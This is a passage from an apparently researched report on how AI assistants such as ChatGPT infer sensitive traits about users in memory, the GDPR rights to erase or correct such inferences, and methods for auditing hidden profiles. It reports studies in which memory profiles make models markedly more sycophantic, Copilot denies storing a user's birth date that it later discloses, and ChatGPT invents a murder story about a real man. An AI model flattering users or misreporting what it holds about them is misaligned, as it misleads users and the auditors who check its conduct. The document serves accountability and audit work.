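Article 17 lets her have data erased if, for example, OpenAI no longer needs them, processed them unlawfully, or has no other legal basis for using them after she withdraws her consent. She doesn't have to prove that the data are wrong, which makes erasure the more promising right against the guess about depression. The two sentences concern her health, and companies usually need explicit consent to use health data. If OpenAI had no such consent, she could argue that it must erase both sentences.

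Article 21 lets her object when OpenAI relies on its legitimate interests to use her data. She has to give reasons relating to her particular situation, and OpenAI must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds, a term the GDPR does not define. If she objects to the use of her data for direct marketing, OpenAI must always stop, though it is debatable whether an ad beside a chat counts as direct marketing.

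Erasure would remove the sentence about depression, but a successful objection would also stop ChatGPT from writing it again. Wachter and Mittelstadt explain in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that people can object to a company deriving new data from existing records. However, Hanna could not object under Article 21 if OpenAI relied on its contract with her instead of its legitimate interests.

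Some lawyers have argued that the right to erasure doesn't cover inferences, or that the money a company spent on producing an inference should outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that almost any business could point to such spending, so people would be able to delete only the data they had supplied themselves. *Nowak*, the case about the trainee accountant's exam, supports them, because the Court of Justice held that the right to erasure could extend to the examiner's comments as well as the candidate's answers.

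### When nobody can prove an inference wrong

To have data corrected, a person generally has to show that the data are inaccurate. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) concludes from European and national case law that this requires objectively verifiable evidence. But it acknowledges that the cases concerned matters such as a date of birth or the date a pupil left a school, which are much easier to check than a prediction. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee whose gender the Hungarian authorities had recorded wrongly, the Court of Justice held that people may have to provide the evidence that can reasonably be required of them, but it did not have to decide what evidence could refute a probability.

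The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines illustrate the difficulty with a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group that is likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if he never becomes ill, because it records only a higher risk. Similarly, a doctor's letter saying that Hanna is well would not disprove that people who write such messages are often depressed.

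Predictions about the future are harder still. If ChatGPT noted that Hanna would probably leave teaching within two years, nobody could check this until the two years had passed. Emotions raise a different problem. If ChatGPT recorded that she had been angry during a chat, only she would know whether that was true, and Häuselmann and Custers point out that her word would not count as objective evidence.

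One could instead test how accurate the guesses are across many users. Suppose ChatGPT described 1,000 people as likely to be depressed and only 100 of them were. The description would be unjustified for Hanna too, whether or not she was depressed. But she could not run this test herself, and OpenAI would first have to find out which users were depressed.

How accurate an inference has to be also depends on its purpose. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice explained that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because they correctly record what he knew. Häuselmann and Custers conclude that a film recommendation can rest on weaker evidence than a loan decision. On this view, a shaky guess about Hanna's mood might be good enough to justify a gentler tone, but not to justify advising her against a demanding job.

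Legal scholars also disagree about whether Article 16 covers opinions. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the case law as letting people correct the data that go into an assessment but not the assessment itself, even if it is objectively wrong. Häuselmann and Custers think this reads too much into the cases. The Court of Justice stopped exam candidates from rewriting their answers and immigration applicants from rewriting a legal analysis, but it did not exclude all opinions from correction. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Hallinan (2020), in *Opinions can be incorrect! In our opinion*, also argue that the duty of accuracy applies to opinions.

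The broader reading fits the text better because Article 16 covers inaccurate personal data without distinguishing facts from inferences. But even if a court adopted that reading, Hanna would have to prove that she was not likely to be depressed.

She could avoid that problem by adding a statement instead of demanding a correction. Häuselmann and Custers discuss a proposal by Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu that a company with good reasons to disagree would keep both versions and have to consider both. They doubt that this would change much, because it is unclear what a company must do with such a statement.

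Adding a note to an inference might work better in ChatGPT than in a credit file, because the model reads its memory as text. If the guess about Hanna's mental health were followed by "Hanna says she was only tired from marking exams", the model could take that into account. But her profile would still refer to her mental health.

### The right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for inferences that are unfounded or intrusive but not provably false. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

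- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. Hanna could ask why OpenAI treated complaints about sleep as evidence of her mental health, why it needed to guess at all, and how often such guesses were right. She would no longer have to argue about whether she was depressed.

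A German law, no longer in force, was a partial precedent for the proposal. From 2010, it required companies that calculated credit scores to use scientifically sound methods and forbade scores based only on a person's address.

Wachter and Mittelstadt intended people to be able to correct verifiable mistakes, but companies would otherwise remain free to form their own judgements, so a challenge would not guarantee a different result. Hanna might receive a full justification and dispute it, and the sentence might still be in the assistant's memory about her.

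Häuselmann and Custers object that companies would claim their methods were reliable, because admitting otherwise would mean confessing to a GDPR breach. A company could even cite its earlier justification when refusing a correction. They also consider terms such as "high-risk" and "important decisions" too vague. The objection about reliability is strong if nobody checks what companies claim. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly anticipated it, writing that companies should not decide on their own whether an inference is too invasive.

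Häuselmann and Custers would instead reverse the burden of proof. If someone contested an automated inference, the company would have to correct it or stop using it, unless it could show that its interests in keeping the inference outweighed the person's. This would help Hanna more directly, because she would only have to dispute the guess about depression.

The right to reasonable inferences would also be hard to apply to AI assistants. A credit agency decides in advance to predict whether people will repay their debts, so it can justify the prediction beforehand. ChatGPT's dreaming can produce almost any sentence about a user, so OpenAI could not justify each one in advance. It could justify or exclude broad categories, such as inferences about health, much as Claude does not save sensitive subjects by default. The EU has not enacted either proposal.

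### False statements about named people

The best-known complaints about AI and accuracy concern what a model tells anyone who asks about a named person, not what an assistant infers about its own user. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it could not make the correction. According to noyb, OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would block all information about him.

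In March 2025 the campaign group noyb brought a more serious case for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it had his home town and the number of his sons right, so a reader who knew him could have found it believable. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model.

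Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* dismisses the complaint about the birth date as nonsense. The article argues that there was no record to correct, because ChatGPT predicts plausible words and does not look up a date in a database. It compares ChatGPT to a friend who guesses someone's birthday wrong.

This explains why OpenAI could not correct the date like a typing error. It doesn't settle the legal question, because the GDPR covers the use and disclosure of personal data as well as their storage. Nolte and colleagues' experiment about the US president also suggests that a model's weights may contain some facts about people. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen,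 with its dates, ages and prison sentence, looked factual.

OpenAI described the practical limits in another case. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of any of their data it had used for training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of its training data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing.

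The complainant also objected under Article 21. OpenAI agreed to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. Neither measure would change models it had already trained. The Irish regulator treated the dispute as resolved when the complainant did not reply to its last letter, almost two years after the original request.

Neither of noyb's complaints has led to a published decision. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the birth-date complaint as pending in autumn 2026. Ireland's regulator was handling Holmen's complaint by October 2026, according to Jansen. noyb had tried to keep that case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that its Dublin office had no real power over the model. The main penalty another European regulator had imposed on OpenAI was Italy's €15 million fine.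 PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled it almost entirely on a procedural point in March 2026.

heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, and that noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. This does not show that OpenAI corrected the model, which might still invent a crime when it answers without searching.

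OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. They must prove their identity, give reasons and link to the relevant chats. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and gives more weight to removal if the information is sensitive or clearly wrong. But it says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so the person has to supply the evidence.

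This procedure does little for Hanna, because ChatGPT is not telling strangers that she is pregnant. Her case is simpler in one respect, because ChatGPT's memory stores information and retrieves it later. Techdirt conceded that a complaint like noyb's would make sense for such a system if the information it retrieved was false. If the memory saved under her account contains the words "is probably pregnant", OpenAI can change that record.

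### Removing an inference from an account

Hanna can first use ChatGPT's own controls to correct the guess, by typing "I'm not pregnant, I was asking for my sister" into the memory summary or saying so in a chat. "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the chats or other sources behind the guess. A user who stops seeing references to a pregnancy could easily think that ChatGPT no longer has the information.

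To get rid of the inference, she has to remove the evidence for it as well as the inference itself. Suppose that, besides asking about cheese and folic acid, she uploaded a leaflet on diet in pregnancy and connected the Gmail account that contains her sister's message. The table follows the steps OpenAI describes.

| Where the information is | What Hanna has to do | What can happen if she doesn't |
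|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Delete the passage about a pregnancy | ChatGPT can keep using it |
| Saved memories | Delete "planning meals for a pregnancy" | The note survives even if she deletes the chat it came from |
| Current and archived chats | Delete those about cheese, folic acid and morning sickness | ChatGPT can draw the same conclusion again |
| Files in her library | Delete the leaflet | ChatGPT can use it as evidence |
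| Gmail | Disconnect it | ChatGPT can find her sister's email |
| Chats that used the email | Delete them separately | They remain after she disconnects Gmail |

She would also have to remember any temporary chat she had saved, because saving it turns it into an ordinary chat that ChatGPT's memory can use. Turning memory off and on again would not remove any of these sources.

Deletion may not take effect immediately either, as Jarin and colleagues' audit suggested. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

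An erasure request under Article 17 could reach parts of the synthesised memory that the summary doesn't show. Hanna should ask OpenAI to erase the inference wherever it is stored, not just the sentence she has seen. She would still have to deal with the chats, because ChatGPT could use them to write the sentence again.

A correction may protect Hanna better than deletion, because the model could infer that she is pregnant again from her next question about Roquefort. If ChatGPT's memory includes the fact that she asks these questions for her sister, the model may be less likely to infer that Hanna herself is pregnant. But the correction stores information about her sister's health, and ChatGPT may change the correction when it updates its memory. Hanna could put "don't assume I'm pregnant" in her custom instructions, which ChatGPT does not rewrite, but models do not always follow such instructions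 fully.

Finding and deleting old information takes a lot of work. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *What should AI forget?* that users often misunderstand what deletion achieves. They collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI to forget something, and used them to define 15 categories of information. They then built FENCE, a filter that keeps a conversation out of memory if it contains information in a category the user has chosen. The assistant can still use that information during the conversation.

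Fifteen people compared FENCE with deleting memories afterwards and said FENCE was easier to use and more trustworthy. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because all of them had already wanted an AI to forget something. The filter also looks for what people disclose, so it might catch a question about folic acid but miss one about Roquefort, and several harmless-looking questions could together suggest a pregnancy.

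An ad interest is much easier to remove. In the AdFisher experiment, deleting a single dating entry reduced the number of dating ads, whereas Hanna would have to make changes in six places. If ChatGPT then stopped warning her about listeria, she could not tell which change had worked, or whether the model had just happened to answer differently that day.

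## How outsiders can test whether a disclosed profile is complete

Suppose OpenAI answers Hanna's access request with forty pages of personal data that don't mention a pregnancy. She can check every entry, but the reply would look the same whether ChatGPT had never inferred a pregnancy or OpenAI had left the inference out. To find out which happened, someone needs a second source of information, such as other accounts, other people's files, OpenAI's own systems or the model itself. The table shows how far five methods can answer the four questions from the start of this comparison.

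| Method | Is the profile complete? | Is the entry used? | Does changing it matter? | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing test accounts | Can expose an omission, but not rule one out | Can show that it is | Can show that it does | Yes, by repeating the experiment |
| Pooling people's data | Can expose an omission, unless every file has it | No | No | Yes, for what the files contain |
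| Inspection by a regulator | Largely, for stored data | Yes, with logs or tests | Yes, with tests | The regulator can |
| Researcher access under EU law | Only for the data requested | Possibly | Possibly | Approved researchers can |
| Reading the model's activations | Only for the traits examined | Yes, if editing the pattern changes the answer | Yes, in the laboratory | Only with access to the model |

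### Comparing test accounts

Researchers without access to Hanna's account can create similar ones and compare the answers, much as AdFisher compared ads. Suppose they open ten ChatGPT accounts on the same day and pick five at random. In those five, they ask Hanna's questions about soft cheese, folic acid and morning sickness. In the other five, they ask the same number of questions about hard cheese, vitamin C and seasickness. A few days later, they start a new chat in each account, ask for a three-course dinner menu with drinks, and note which menus contain no alcohol.

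As in the example of the ten AdFisher agents, the p-value is the share of the 252 possible splits that would have produced a difference in the expected direction at least as large as the one observed.

| Alcohol-free menus after pregnancy questions | Alcohol-free menus after other questions | Splits at least as extreme | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 252 | 0.004 |
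| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 252 | 0.024 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 252 | 0.024 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26 of 252 | 0.103 |

With ten accounts, even a perfect result can't give a p-value below about 0.004, and one stray menu in each group raises it above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Researchers who test many traits need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. A common correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so a perfect result from ten accounts can pass only if they run at most twelve tests.

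If the menus differ, the researchers can open the memory pages and download the exports of the first five accounts. If nothing there explains the missing wine, the disclosed profile probably omits something. But ChatGPT might instead have looked up the old chats, which are visible in the history. The researchers could make this less likely by deleting the chats and keeping the memory, as Jarin and colleagues did.

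Outsiders still wouldn't know what ChatGPT had inferred. The inference could be that the user was ill or that they didn't drink alcohol. Datta and colleagues had the same difficulty with websites, because a page about one subject usually covers others too.

A second experiment could test whether ChatGPT uses an entry and whether deleting it works. The researchers would ask ChatGPT on all ten accounts to remember that the user is pregnant, then delete that entry from five of them. If wine returned only to the menus of those five, it would show that ChatGPT had been using the entry and that the deletion had worked.

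Setting up such accounts takes patience. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) wanted ChatGPT to remember political opinions without asking it to. They repeated their statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved nothing. When they discussed abortion instead, it saved a memory after eight messages, then immediately saved a one-line statement about diversity programmes. It saved no memory from eleven messages supporting gun rights.

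Automation makes testing easier, but providers can obstruct it. Jarin and colleagues had to operate the assistants through a browser because the companies' programming interfaces lacked the long-term memory feature. They dropped xAI's assistant, Grok, because its bot detection kept blocking them. Their data collection took about 400 hours. A provider could also treat suspected test accounts differently from ordinary ones. Datta and colleagues acknowledged that Google might have noticed that all their simulated users shared one internet address.

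Researchers can learn more by giving an assistant a task that depends on a piece of information than by asking whether it has that information. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, Copilot denied storing a user's date of birth when asked directly, but disclosed it in response to another kind of prompt.

### Why answers are harder to compare than ads

AdFisher could identify an ad by its title and web address and count how often it appeared. An assistant writes a new answer each time, with words chosen partly at random, so Hanna could ask for the same menu twice and get wine in only one of the answers. A difference between two accounts' answers may therefore be due to chance.

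Small experiments can easily miss even large effects because of random variation. Suppose ChatGPT leaves out alcohol for 40 per cent of accounts with the pregnancy questions and 10 per cent of the others. With one menu per account, researchers would detect this difference only about 5 per cent of the time in the ten-account experiment, but more than 90 per cent of the time with fifty accounts in each group. Finding no difference in a small experiment is therefore very weak evidence that a profile is complete.

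Asking each account the same question twenty times gives a steadier average. But all twenty answers draw on the same memory, so researchers should count each account's average as one observation. Treating the answers from ten accounts as 200 independent observations would exaggerate the evidence. Researchers should also ask in temporary chats that can read the memory but not add to it, or the first question could affect the later answers.

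Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Counting menus without wine is simple, but it would miss a more reassuring tone or a suggestion that ChatGPT left out. A person or another model can rate these differences without knowing which group an answer came from, although both make mistakes. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the answers, because two sets of long texts will always differ in some way.

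Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared random variation with the variation between real users. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same questions into their own accounts, and repeatedly put those questions to the underlying models without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without user history named Tesla 93 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in users' accounts.

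Random variation in the models can't easily explain a gap that large. But the users' histories weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't show which traits or memories made the difference. Some of the gap may not come from personalisation. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that a model tested through a programming interface can behave differently in the chatbot that people use.

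### What comparison studies have found

In most studies, researchers write an invented user profile into the model's context, which is easier than creating accounts. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding with 33 usable questions. One question is what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns he will be promoted. The user's circumstances should not affect the answer, because the question is about Kevin.

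Yet adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91 per cent of questions correctly without a profile, 80 per cent when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77 per cent when the user was disadvantaged. The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one question on the test and is much smaller than the drop from adding either profile.

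Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, separated these two effects by giving models harmless multi-step tasks under three conditions: no information about the user, a short biography mentioning an office job and ordinary hobbies, and the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table gives average task scores in per cent.

| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health sentence |
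|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |

The middle column shows that more than half of the decline appeared as soon as the models received a biography about office work and films. Without that column, one might blame the mental health sentence for the whole decline, but the sentence's own effect on these tasks was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. An experiment on the note that Hanna "is likely to be depressed" should therefore compare it with a mundane note of similar length, not with an empty memory.

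Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar effect with real conversations. They collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and tested how readily models sided with a user who asked for personal advice. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33 per cent and GPT-4.1 Mini 16 per cent, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. But invented conversations unrelated to the user also made Gemini 9 per cent more agreeable, so some of its increase may have come from having any earlier conversation in its context.

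The study also found that political explanations reflected the user's own views more strongly only when the model could accurately infer those views from the chats. This result links the changed answers to an inference about the user more directly than a change in agreeableness does.

An assistant can also treat people differently by leaving something out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice and listed the options that would be useful to each person. They checked which options the models omitted and whether the omissions correlated with traits such as gender, age or income. If ChatGPT stopped suggesting that Hanna seek promotion because it thought she was about to have a baby, she would have no way to notice, but this method could detect the pattern across many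 users.

When the models had personal information, scores across 13 models worsened by an average of 42 per cent for this narrowing of options, 46 per cent for bringing up irrelevant personal details, and 62 per cent for excessive agreement. The researchers tested a profile and retrieved conversations both separately and together, and the profile generally worsened scores the most. Other language models did much of the scoring, so the percentages are less reliable than a count of right and wrong answers.

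A model can adapt its answers to a user even without a profile. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested how signs of identity in a user's writing affected answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. Users could not have learned this from a memory page, because the models took the cues from the questions themselves.

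These studies show that personal information can change answers, but an invented profile only approximates a commercial assistant's memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that adding written profiles often made answers vary more than they did among real users, so such tests may exaggerate the effect. The instructions for a simulated memory can also produce part of the result. In a pilot experiment for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models updated their notes on a user after each of eight messages and were told to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The paper acknowledges that this makes profiles more likely to grow, and relies instead on the differences between models.

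Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used ChatGPT's own memory. The account with Republican-leaning opinions in its memory received answers that mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while the Democratic-leaning account saw more of "democracy" and "global", even though the questions weren't directly about those opinions. The study is a useful demonstration, but it had only one memory account for each side. Two accounts can be split in only two ways, so a permutation test could never give a p-value below 0.5, and the study can't rule out chance.

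### Pooling the data people receive

Researchers can also ask many people to request their data, then compare the files. Suppose OpenAI stores a particular score for one user in twenty. Hanna's file would probably not contain it, so she would not learn from it that such scores exist. But if 100 randomly chosen users donated their files, and OpenAI disclosed the score whenever it had one, there would be about a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one file contained it. Hanna could then ask OpenAI whether it had calculated that score for her.

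Researchers could also run an experiment by randomly assigning half the volunteers to ask for "all my personal data" and the other half to make the same request but also name predicted age, conversation ratings and synthesised memory. If only the second group received conversation ratings, OpenAI's replies to the first group were probably incomplete. The files that Dash and colleagues studied probably came from ChatGPT's export tool, so they can't show how OpenAI responds to differently worded formal requests.

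Pooling files can't reveal a gap that every file shares. If OpenAI removed all inferences about health before replying, a thousand files would be consistent with one another and still be incomplete. Volunteers could sometimes expose such a gap by adding screenshots of their settings and of answers that seem to rely on information missing from their files. But the files alone can't show whether ChatGPT uses an entry, or whether correcting it changes anything.

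### What a regulator can demand

Regulators can investigate a company from the inside. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority audit a company, order it to provide information, and obtain access to its premises, its equipment, and all the personal data and other information the authority needs for its tasks. If the authority finds a breach of the GDPR, it can order the company to answer a user's request properly, correct or erase data, or stop the processing.

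A regulator could check Hanna's file by asking OpenAI for a list of every kind of data it links to an account and comparing the list with the file. It could also ask for the full context that ChatGPT sent to the model for a sample of the replies she received. If the context contained "is probably pregnant" and her file did not, the regulator would know the file was incomplete. It could then have OpenAI run the model with and without that statement to see whether it affected the answers. It could also examine comparable accounts to judge whether OpenAI treated her like similar users, much as the expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case wanted.

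This is the best of the five methods for checking stored data, but a regulator still depends on OpenAI to describe its systems accurately and may not know what to ask for. OpenAI may already have deleted the relevant logs, and it would have no record of a guess that existed only in the model's activations. Investigations can also take years, and a regulator may keep the technical details confidential, in which case Hanna might learn only that the regulator was satisfied.

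No European regulator appears to have published an investigation into how an AI assistant's memory profiles its users. Italy's case against OpenAI, which led to a fine that a Rome court later annulled, was mainly about training data, transparency and age checks. Regulators have broad powers on paper, but no known case yet shows how well those powers work on an assistant's memory.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

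From January 2027, some researchers may also be able to request data from OpenAI under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks in the EU and how well a company reduces them. Applicants must go through a national regulator, which checks, among other things, that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

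A study of hidden profiles could qualify, because the European Commission counts negative effects on fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being among the systemic risks. Researchers might ask how often ChatGPT's memory contains a health conclusion that the memory summary omits, or how often the age prediction is wrong for adults. The answers would describe users in general, so Hanna could not use them to determine whether her own file was complete.

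As with the Act's other duties, it is uncertain whether Article 40 covers ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service. If the same reasoning applied to ChatGPT, researchers might get data about how it selects web pages but not about its memory.

There is also an argument for a broader reading. According to Hajdari, the Commission said ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The word "including" suggests that answers without a web search might count too. If memory influences which sources ChatGPT chooses, the search function would also be hard to study without studying memory. Even under this reading, OpenAI can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose confidential information or create a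 serious security risk.

Article 40(12) covers more researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, but only gives them access to data that are publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That could help with public custom GPTs, but it would not give researchers access to Hanna's ChatGPT memory, which only she and OpenAI can see.

The first requests will show how much researchers can obtain. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. No one has yet been able to use it to study an assistant's memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that companies could give researchers anonymised user profiles, or statistically similar artificial ones, which would protect privacy better than sharing real accounts.

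### Looking inside the model

A comparison experiment can detect a guess only if it changes the answer. The provider, or an auditor with access to the model's activations, can use a probe to look for the guess itself. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) did this in *Reading Between the Prompts* with three open models and 14,000 artificial conversations. In one example, a user says he is male and then talks about clothing design, a stereotypically female hobby, and Gemma 2 comes to represent him as a woman.

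All three models made some assumptions about gender that contradicted what the user had told them. A data export could not reveal this, because it would contain the user's correct statement even though the model might be answering on the opposite assumption. Asking the model wouldn't be reliable either, because some models declined to state a user's traits even when the researchers could detect them in the models' internal workings.

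However, two ways of reading the same model can disagree. The probes identified traits perfectly in the users' introductions, on which the researchers had trained them. After six more rounds of neutral conversation, the probe for OLMo 2 identified users' stated age group in only 67 per cent of cases. When the researchers had the model continue the sentence "I think the age of this user is", it still gave the highest probability to the right group about 90 per cent of the time. Either the two methods were measuring different things or the probe had become less accurate. A dashboard would show users only one of the two readings.

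There is still a good case for showing people such readings. No other disclosure could reveal a guess the provider never stores, and seeing the guess could let a user correct it. Without any display, a man whom the model takes for a woman has no reason to think anything needs correcting. Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to shift the model's internal representation of the user back towards the identity the user had stated, which largely countered the stereotypes.

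The case against showing users these readings is strongest for sensitive traits. If OpenAI showed Hanna the reading "pregnant: 80 per cent", it would turn a pattern that lasted a few seconds into a readable statement about her health. If OpenAI also stored the reading under her account, a hacker or a colleague who borrowed her laptop might see it. OpenAI would probably need her explicit consent, as for other health data, because the Court of Justice held in a 2022 Lithuanian case that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly.

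OpenAI would have to build a pregnancy detector to offer the display, and it might later want to use that detector for advertising. Probes also often misclassify natural conversations, so many users would receive alarming readings that were wrong.

A provider could reduce these risks by running a probe only when a user asks, showing the result once and storing nothing. It could also leave out traits such as health, religion and sexuality, though users may have the most reason to check those. It would be safer to let independent auditors test the model for these traits with invented users and publish the results. Suppose they found that the model treats the user as pregnant in 70 per cent of conversations like Hanna's, and that this usually leads to a listeria warning. That would explain her warning better than an unreliable probe reading of her own chat, without creating a record about her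 health.
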